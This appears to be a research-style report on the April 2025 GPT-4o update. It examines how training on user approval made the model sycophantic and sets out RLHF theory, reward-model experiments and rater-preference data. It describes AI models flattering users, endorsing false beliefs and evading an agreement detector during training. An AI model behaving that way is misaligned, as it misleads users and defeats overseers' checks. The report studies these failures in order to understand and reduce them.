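OpenAI had good results from its evaluations and users but an unfavorable opinion from its experts. It decided to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". A week later, it said this was the wrong call. According to the Times, performance metrics won out over vibes. Willison, relying only on the company's post, also thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

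There was a case for launching HH. Only a few experts objected, and no one could show that their objection was more than a matter of taste. Testers who know the old version well often find a new one strange, so a company that held back every update that felt off would release very little. HH also had real improvements, and OpenAI thought of updates as reversible. On the podcast, Chen and Turley defended releasing models early, learning from how people use them, and rolling back what doesn't work, much as with ordinary software. Chen was pleased with how quickly the company had reacted to the sycophancy.

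OpenAI had other warnings besides the experts' unease, which weakens this case. It had a written rule against sycophancy, and some staff had warned about overusing user signals. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI could have justified a few days' delay without proof that HH was sycophantic. Someone could have written a hundred prompts describing bad plans and counted how often HH and the March version each praised the plans.

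OpenAI's habits help explain why it based its decision on the numbers. Turley told the Times that in early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. This was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. On the podcast, Turley said that OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT but cares about long-term retention, because a person who comes back after three months must be getting something of value. That distinction is reasonable, and retention is a better measure than minutes spent, but the figure that four employees remember from HH's test was daily return, which is closer to a measure of habit than to proof of value after three months.

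### Approval in training and in selection

User approval therefore influenced the April update twice, first as part of the reward during training and then as one of the factors OpenAI used to choose which trained candidate to release. Choosing between candidates partly by user approval also optimizes for approval, even if training does not.

To see how much, suppose there were five finalists whose flattery differed only by chance, and that flattery had a correlation of 0.5 with how well users liked them. These numbers are also invented. On average, the best liked of the five would be about 1.2 standard deviations more popular than the typical candidate, and so about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering, even though nobody had aimed at flattery. If training on thumbs ratings had already made all five more flattering, selection would add to that.

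The A/B test also didn't independently check the new reward, since both measured what users liked. Schechner and colleagues suggest that the overlap was even closer, because OpenAI used head-to-head comparisons by users both to train its models and to calculate an internal "win rate" for judging them. One person involved described the method as training a model to share users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

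OpenAI overruled the Model Behavior team's opinion, which was the only check that could detect flattery and did not depend on users' approval.

### What OpenAI promised

Across the two posts, OpenAI committed itself to a long list of changes. On training and on the product, OpenAI said on 29 April that it would:

- revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction
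- refine its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy
- build more guardrails for honesty and transparency
- let users give real-time feedback that directly influences their conversations, and choose among several default personalities
- explore ways for a broader public to influence ChatGPT's default behavior.

The promises of 2 May were mostly about how it decides to release a model. OpenAI said it would:

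- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, on qualitative evidence if need be, even when A/B results look good
- add evaluations for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing in the final decision
- in some cases, add an "alpha" phase in which users who opt in try a model before launch
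- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations
- make people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a more meaningful part of its safety work.

The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is the most relevant to what happened in April, because under that rule Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH. Applying the rule takes judgment, so its value depends on who decides and how much they mind losing a rise in daily users. The sycophancy evaluations are more mechanical and should be harder to ignore. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main takeaway was that it urgently needed such tests.

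OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings or state a limit on their weight. The closest it came was a commitment to favor long-term satisfaction, but it did not say how it would measure that, and HH had beaten its rivals on the obvious measure, whether people come back. The company later told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In December 2025 Altman was again asking staff for "better use of user signals".

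### What OpenAI has not published

Outsiders can't check the explanation of the training fault because OpenAI withheld nearly all the information they would need. It did not publish the weights of its reward signals before or after the update, or how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward. It gave no figures from the A/B test, such as the number of participants, the duration or the size of HH's lead. It also published no evaluation scores for the April update, including on the sycophancy tests it later built, which it could have used to compare HH with the March version. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July 2025 that the company had offered only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details or independent verification. It also asked who had approved the release, which OpenAI did not disclose in either post.

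The most useful missing evidence would be an ablation, in which engineers retrain a model without one component and compare the results. If HH without the thumbs reward had been no more sycophantic than the March version, and HH without the memory changes had been as sycophantic as HH itself, the case against the thumbs reward would be strong. If removing any one of several changes had fixed the problem, OpenAI would be right that a combination of changes caused it. Only OpenAI could run this experiment, since only it has the model, the ratings and the other rewards. Researchers at Meta have run a comparable one on their own system.

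Hill and Valentino-DeVries write in the Times that after the rollback, teams at OpenAI examined HH's ingredients and discovered "the culprit", which was that in training they had "weighted too heavily the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked". This is a firmer claim than any in OpenAI's post of 2 May, which described user feedback as one of several contributors. The Times does not describe how the teams reached this finding, so it could rest on ablations or on an educated guess. The wording also leaves unclear whether the fault lay in the thumbs reward or in some other use of conversations that people had liked.

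The causal claim rests on the word of OpenAI and its employees. Their accounts deserve some trust because the company admitted that it had overruled its own experts, which it had no reason to invent, and because the two posts, Chen, Jang, Depue and the anonymous sources of two newspapers all point to users' feedback. But these sources are not independent. Most of them would have heard the conclusions of the same internal review, so if the review was wrong, they would probably all be wrong. It seems likely that training on users' approval made the April update more sycophantic. It is unknown how much of the change this training accounts for, compared with memory, newer data and the unnamed changes that OpenAI referred to as "among others".

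More evidence could still come out. In November 2025, Georgetown Law called on AI companies to publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations whenever they detect sycophancy, and to document who authorized each release. Tech Times reports that in June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 state attorneys general for records on advertising, user engagement and retention, the treatment of minors and seniors, and model sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The records could include HH's test results and the review that followed the rollback, though the states may never make them public.

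## Theory: when training for approval makes a model agree more

Even without OpenAI's data, outsiders can work out when training on people's approval makes a model agree with them more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, in an idealized form of RLHF, agreement increases when the agreeing answers a model already gives tend to earn higher rewards than its other answers. The paper traces those rewards back to raters' preferences.

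### Sycophancy as a rate

The theory starts with prompts that contain a false belief. In one example from the paper, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A user can also imply the belief, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about a topic.

Call the prompt *x* and the response *y*. Let *A*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. A model, written π, gives each possible response some probability. Its sycophancy is its expected rate of agreement on prompts drawn from a set *D* in which the user is always wrong:

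$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

If a model endorses the muscle myth in 20 of every 100 answers, its rate on that prompt is 20%. *S* is the average of these rates over all the prompts.

This definition is narrower than OpenAI's because it leaves out flattery and validation that don't involve a factual claim. But the result about training holds for any feature that a response can have or lack, so *A* could instead record whether a response calls a business plan genius.

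### How training reweights answers

Shapira and colleagues use the standard description of what RLHF tries to achieve. For each prompt, training looks for the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_base, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. β is the optimization pressure. When β is large, the penalty is small, and training can move the model a long way to increase the reward.

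This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An extra unit of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at pressure 1, and 7.4 times as likely at pressure 2. In this idealized picture, training makes some responses more common and others rarer, but it never creates a response that the starting model could not have written.

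The change in agreement on a prompt follows from this solution:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So agreement increases exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, the ones that agree tend to get the larger factors. When pressure is low, the result simplifies to

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

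where *p* is the starting rate of agreement and the two *r̄* terms are the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Under light training, then, it is enough to compare two averages. If agreeing answers earn more on average, agreement goes up. Shapira and colleagues call the difference the mean reward gap.

### A worked example

If a starting model endorses the muscle myth 20% of the time, its odds of agreement are 20 to 80, or 0.25. When every agreeing answer gets exactly 1 more unit of reward than every correcting one, pressure of 1 multiplies those odds by 2.72, to 0.68, which is an agreement rate of about 40%. Pressure of 2 multiplies the starting odds by 7.39 and raises the rate to about 65%.

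| Pressure (β) | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 65% | 7% |
| 5 | 148 | 97% | 60% |

The penalty stops training at 40% when the pressure is 1. If correcting answers earn 0 and agreeing answers earn 1, moving from 20% to 40% raises the average reward from 0.20 to 0.40 and incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a net score of about 0.30. Continuing to 65% would raise the reward to 0.65 but increase the penalty to 0.47, leaving a net score of 0.17, which is below the 0.20 the model would get with no training.

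The last column shows why training shifts a model less when it confidently knows the answer. The same reward gap multiplies the odds of endorsing the myth by the same factor, but if a model almost never endorses it, those odds start so low that the increase is small. In the low-pressure formula, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for the model that starts at 20% and about 0.01 for the model that starts at 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks.

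Enough pressure overcomes this protection, as the bottom row shows. The protection also varies by subject, since a model can strongly favor one answer about muscle and fat but not about whether a user should quit her job. The theory therefore predicts the largest increases in agreement where the starting model doesn't strongly favor one answer, which probably includes many questions about plans, creative work and personal decisions. Many of the April complaints were about these subjects, but that is weak evidence for the theory because several other explanations predict it too.

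### When averages mislead

In the example, every agreeing answer earned the same reward. Real rewards vary, and the exponential factor gives most of the weight to the answers with the highest rewards, so a few unusual answers can determine whether training makes the model agree more.

Suppose correcting answers always score 1. Agreeing answers score 0 in 95% of cases and 5 in the other 5%, perhaps when they include an especially charming compliment. Agreeing answers average 0.25, so from the averages alone we would expect training to reduce agreement. At pressure 0.5, agreement does fall, from 20% to 19%. At pressure 1, it rises to 43%, because stronger training gives much more weight to the few answers that score 5. A developer who tested this reward with gentle training would have seen a slight improvement.

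Shapira and colleagues construct an opposite case, in which agreement first rises as optimization pressure grows, then falls because of a few excellent corrections. The exact covariance condition covers both cases, but a developer has to know the pressure and the full distribution of rewards to use it.

### From raters to rewards

Training can only amplify an existing reward gap. In RLHF, the gap comes from the comparisons that the reward model learned from. For a given prompt, the relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects her. Comparing two agreeing responses gives no direct information about whether agreement is preferred to correction.

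Let *P* be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response in a mixed pair. The theory summarizes raters' bias as the average log-odds over all mixed pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

*B* is 0 if raters choose the agreeing response half the time in every pair, and 1 if they choose it 73% of the time in every pair. A *B* of 1 is the reward gap in the worked example, so a preference of about three to one is enough to raise a model's agreement from 20% to 65% at pressure 2.

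When raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the data are unlimited, *B* equals the mean reward gap. Real choices never fit perfectly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap stays positive as long as *B* is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, any *B* above 0.22 guarantees a gap in favor of agreement. Below the threshold there is no guarantee, and the paper includes a case with four responses in which *B* is positive but the gap is negative.

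Raters who usually prefer agreement do not necessarily produce a reward for it. The log-odds of a lopsided defeat are large and negative, so a few responses that raters detest can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are appalling and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but *B* is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model on average scores agreement slightly below correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority for agreement short of unanimity.

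However, the exact formula shows that agreement in this example falls only while pressure is below about 0.1. At pressure 1, it rises from 20% to 25%, because training suppresses the appalling responses that would have caused a scandal and then favors the mild ones. The model therefore becomes more sycophantic overall.

*B* measures a bias toward siding with whoever is asking. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove this bias, because raters can reward opposite responses when each agrees with the user who asked.

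### Ratings by the person who asked

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may like a kind or face-saving response even when she knows the user is wrong. She may also prefer responses that match her own beliefs, which favors agreement whenever she shares the user's mistake.

Because of the second reason, it matters who rates the responses. An independent rater shares the mistake only some of the time, while the person who wrote the prompt nearly always does. The paper therefore conjectures that RLHF produces more sycophantic rewards and models when people rate responses to their own prompts.

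A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Assume that 10% of people believe the muscle myth, that nobody is trying to be kind or wants flattery, and that everyone picks the response matching their own belief 80% of the time. Independent raters then choose the agreeing response in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, of mixed pairs, and *B* is about −1. If the believers rate the responses to their own questions, they choose it 80% of the time, and *B* is about 1.4. Training at pressure 1 would move a model from 20% agreement to 8% with the independent ratings, and to 50% with the believers' own.

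Thumbs ratings and users' choices between two ChatGPT answers both fit this case, because both come from the person who wrote the prompt. The choices fit the theory more closely because they are comparisons, which *B* requires, and a lone thumbs-up is not. The results about reweighting still apply to thumbs ratings because they hold for any reward, however a company produced it.

The conjecture could be wrong. Users bear the consequences of a wrong answer, so they have a reason to want a correct one, and a user who admits she isn't sure may welcome a correction. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and OpenAI has not released the ratings that would let others test it on ChatGPT.

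Some older evidence suggests that users and outsiders judge the same system differently. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solving crosswords with AI help clearly preferred one model, although it improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles and they did worse with it on another. The researchers suggested that users had mistaken confident, fluent misinformation for help. This is a reason to distrust users' ratings, but it doesn't show whether users rate agreement more highly.

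A better test may be possible with existing data. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries rated responses to prewritten prompts and then to prompts of their own. A researcher could check whether the same people favored agreement more when they had written the prompt, after adjusting for topic and for the fixed order of the tasks. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded this dataset and two others for agreement and found only a weak overall preference for it, but they did not separate the results by who had written the prompt.

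### Checking the theory on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user responds to the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

The researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's position in half of them and correct the user in the other half. They scored the responses with reward models trained on human comparisons and compared the average scores of the two groups. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion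 to 7 billion parameters.

So these reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts, and light training should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. Whether training raises agreement overall depends on the size of the gaps in reward between the two and on how often the starting model agrees on each kind of prompt.

The paper acknowledges that the two sets of responses may differ in style as well as in agreement, because they came from different instructions. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or hedge less, and the reward models' scores may reflect those differences. Some of the prompts are also odd. One asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue, which leaves no false belief to correct.

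The researchers' second check was whether the gap predicts what happens under optimization pressure. They used best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This applies pressure without training, and a larger *N* applies more. If a model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, the best of 4 responses will agree 59% of the time and the best of 16 will agree 97%.

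On prompts where the reward gap favored agreement, sycophancy increased with *N*, and on prompts where it favored correction, sycophancy fell. The method partly guarantees this result, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and then pick the responses. The test is still informative because the gap, measured on responses that other models had been instructed to write, predicted the direction of change for responses that a new model wrote without such instructions. That new model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, as the theory would predict if the reward favored agreement overall, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

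### A penalty for agreement

If the reward gap drives the increase, a developer can try to cancel it by subtracting an amount λ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)$$

Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. Let *m*₁ be the average of the factor e^(β*r*) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and *m*₀ the average over its correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀. The penalty multiplies them by a further e^(−βλ). For agreement to stay where it started, the two effects must cancel:

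$$e^{-\beta\lambda}\,\frac{m_1}{m_0} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If *m*₁ is smaller than *m*₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the worked example *m*₁/*m*₀ is e^β, so λ is 1 at any pressure. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every agreeing response removes its advantage, and the model still agrees 20% of the time. A penalty of 0.5 would remove half the advantage, and agreement at pressure 2 would reach 40% instead of the 65% it reaches without a penalty.

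The correction does not reduce the starting model's own sycophancy. It applies the same penalty to all agreeing responses to a prompt, so training can still favor clearer and better-written responses, both among those that agree and among those that don't. The paper proves that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the corrected model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the authors also derive a single average penalty, which will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. They did not train a model with either version. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement signal from a reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection.

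All of this requires a detector that reliably identifies agreement and can also identify when the user is wrong. Otherwise, the penalty also applies when a model correctly agrees with a user, for example that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Agreement can be hard to detect when a response endorses a belief by omission. Training makes this problem worse because it favors whatever the detector misses.

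Suppose the worked example includes a detector that catches four in five agreeing responses and never flags any others. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time and the detector flags 16% of responses. During training at pressure 2 with λ = 1, the agreeing responses that the detector misses keep their full reward advantage. Afterward, the detector flags only 13% of responses, so the model appears to have improved, but the true rate of agreement has risen to 36%. The detector now misses nearly two-thirds of agreeing responses.

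Attempts to remove agreement from reward models have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an experiment on five of them. In each, the researchers found and removed a direction in the model's internal activity that separated agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing. They measured how often a model that had been right switched to the user's wrong suggestion. This rate fell from 37% to 16% for one model on one set of questions, but rose from 76% to 89% for another on math problems. Like a penalty, this method relies on being able to isolate agreement.

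### Where the idealizations matter

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models have to generalize from limited data, and training stops short of the optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these imperfections could alter the predicted effects.

An experiment on an open model suggests that generalization can itself cause sycophancy, even when the preference data does not reward false agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Yet in pairs where exactly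 one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Judged by those pairs alone, the data should have made the model less sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that had written the responses. In half of the data, the preferred response always came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The large model was about 22 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. Training apparently taught OLMo to resemble the large model in general, including in its tendency to give in. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

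This is consistent with the theorem about reweighting, since training had in effect created a reward for giving in. But it shows that such a reward can arise even when raters don't favor agreement. The theory traces the reward back to raters by assuming that the data reflect people's preferences on every kind of prompt, and this data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputes an answer.

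The theory also takes the starting model as given. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training with three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on example responses, but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For OLMo 3, one of the three models, the rate of giving up correct answers rose from 60.5% to 63.8%, a much smaller increase than Blank and colleagues found with a different set of objections. The effect of preference training seems to depend heavily on the test. Much of a model's sycophancy can predate RLHF, and a theory of how RLHF changes a model cannot explain that part.

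Raters' preferences may also be skewed for reasons unrelated to agreement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that paid raters working under stress or on distressing material may come to prefer more validating responses. If a fifth of the ratings came from raters in that state, and they were 15 percentage points more likely to pick such a response, the overall preference for it would move from 50% to 53%. The reward gap would be about 0.12, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not shrink it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it, but has no direct evidence that it happens in RLHF.

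### Applying the theory to GPT-4o

Predicting how the thumbs reward changed GPT-4o would require knowing how often the previous version flattered or agreed with users, how much more reward those responses earned, and how strongly OpenAI optimized the model for reward. OpenAI has not published any of these figures.

The reward in the theory would also have to be OpenAI's whole mixture of signals. As in the earlier example of two weighted rewards, strengthening the thumbs signal or weakening the primary signal can produce the same change in the combined reward gap, so the theory cannot be used to determine which change was responsible in April.

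It does suggest that the model's starting point mattered. If the March version was already too sycophantic, as Altman thought, the new reward probably added more flattery to it than it would have added to a version that rarely flattered. Similarly, the model starting at 20% moved much further than the one starting at 1%.

OpenAI could measure the reward gap without retraining anything. It could take a set of prompts, each with flattering and candid responses, and score the responses under both the pre-April reward mixture and the new one. If the new mixture favored flattery on many more prompts, that would be good evidence that the reward changes caused the sycophancy. If the results were similar, the cause was more likely something else, such as the newer training data.

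## Ratings data and user studies: how strongly people prefer agreement

Whether training on approval makes a model more sycophantic depends on what people approve of. Researchers have studied this using archives of rated responses, thumbs ratings from a deployed chatbot and experiments with volunteers. In most of the archives, raters prefer agreement only slightly, but the preference is much stronger in some kinds of conversation, including some in which the user is wrong.

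### The first evidence

Some researchers had long suspected that human ratings reward sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic examined ratings data for evidence of this. They first tested five assistants from three companies and found that all five were sycophantic. For instance, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it.

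The researchers then took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices when the others were equal. No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win, though people who cite the paper tend to omit this.

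In a second test, the team collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three responses to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the endorsement, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction gave no details. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher about 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

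The crowdworkers in this test did not hold the misconceptions, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. The test therefore measured whether a convincing falsehood can fool a third party, not whether people like hearing that they are right. Sharma and colleagues expected these independent raters to be more reliable than people who held the misconceptions, but thumbs ratings come from users judging responses to their own beliefs.

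The results were mixed when the team optimized responses against the Claude 2 reward model. Choosing the response it scored highest, out of as many as 32, made two kinds of sycophancy rarer. But two kinds became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. One of these, repeating a user's mistake without correcting it, had become rarer when the team selected responses by score. The paper therefore concluded only that human preferences are probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

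### Advice, and what comes before the ratings

Many of the worst replies in April 2025 concerned people's decisions and feelings, which a test built on misconceptions doesn't cover. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. On this evidence, raters reward a gentle tone in advice but don't clearly reward going along with a bad premise, which is more harmful.

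Other researchers have questioned whether ratings are the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was in place before preference training. They also identified a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In two of the three model families, example responses and preference data scored about the same on average. But there were far more example responses, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model consisted of them. This evidence is suggestive, since a dataset can activate a direction without having taught the model anything.

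Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer because a user objected, while every post-trained version did. But Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78% of the time. The results may differ because base models have not learned to hold a conversation, which makes them hard to test in one. Both teams found the behavior in models that had learned only from example responses.

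Yao and colleagues also found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

This doesn't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause of the April update's sycophancy. GPT-4o had been through all these stages long before April, and an extra reward could still have made it more sycophantic.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

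A preference for agreement is a problem only when the agreement is wrong. Most earlier analyses of ratings did not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta set out to do so.

The researchers built an automated grader that first assigns each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, unsupported and contested. Personal experiences and religious or value-based claims have their own labels, so they don't have to be classed as true or false. The grader then scores the response from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). If the response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, the grader marks it as inappropriate agreement. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and matched experts' agreed verdicts on 93% of another 99.

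The team applied the grader to 41,783 interactions from three collections of human choices. The first was HH-RLHF, the data the Anthropic team had used, where crowdworkers judged responses as if the requests were their own. The second was Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LM Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions. The third was Community Alignment, the five-country dataset in which people rated responses to both prewritten prompts and their own.

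For each dataset they calculated a margin, which is the share of pairs where the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share where it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three. The overall figures conceal large differences between kinds of claim:

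| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators like agreement and so teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. Preferred responses were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and almost equally likely in Community Alignment.

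That is a fair reading of the three datasets together, but Chatbot Arena most resembles OpenAI's user feedback because its voters, like ChatGPT's users, judge replies to their own messages. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid facts. An invalid moral claim might come from someone who wants to hear that a cruel act was justified. The contrast with Community Alignment fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt.

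It does not prove the conjecture, because the datasets differ in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters just pick a favorite, while the design of Community Alignment may encourage people to think about values. The users and their questions also differ. The figure of 23.4 comes from one slice of one dataset, and that slice may contain little more than the hundred pairs the researchers required to report a result.

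Raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, the margin favoring agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF, which used paid crowdworkers, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Paid crowdworkers may take more care with serious questions, which the public voters apparently did not do.

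### Why a small preference can matter

A margin of 9 or 10 points is harmless in a single choice, but training can amplify it. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If agreement alone caused this advantage and a reward model learned it exactly, light training (a pressure of 1) would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to only 26%, according to the amplification formula in the theory section. A pressure of 5 would raise it to 60%. With the much weaker preference in Community Alignment, the same pressure would raise it to 29%.

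Averages also understate the problem because training adjusts a model's behavior separately on each kind of prompt, so a preference for honesty about tax law does not cancel a preference for flattery about a family quarrel. For invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won about 62% of the time assuming no ties, and about 74% assuming ties were as common as on the rest of the site. The higher figure is close to the three-to-one preference that raised a model's agreement from 20% to 65% in the worked example.

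Any reward used in practice also favors qualities that compete with flattery, and optimizing for it strengthens those qualities too. This is probably why selecting responses with the Claude 2 reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy.

### Judges that are not people

Companies now often replace human raters with a language model that grades responses against written criteria. This could remove the bias toward agreement, but only if the criteria don't favor agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this risk by choosing 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asking Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The criteria for social harmony, for example, favored avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

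The researchers then used these criteria to train copies of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. For each value, they trained one copy to express it and another to express its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained to express the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and grew throughout training. It was widest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

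The effect is small, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, the experiment shows that a company could stop using thumbs ratings and train its model toward flattery anyway, by telling an automated judge to reward supportive answers.

### User profiles and memory

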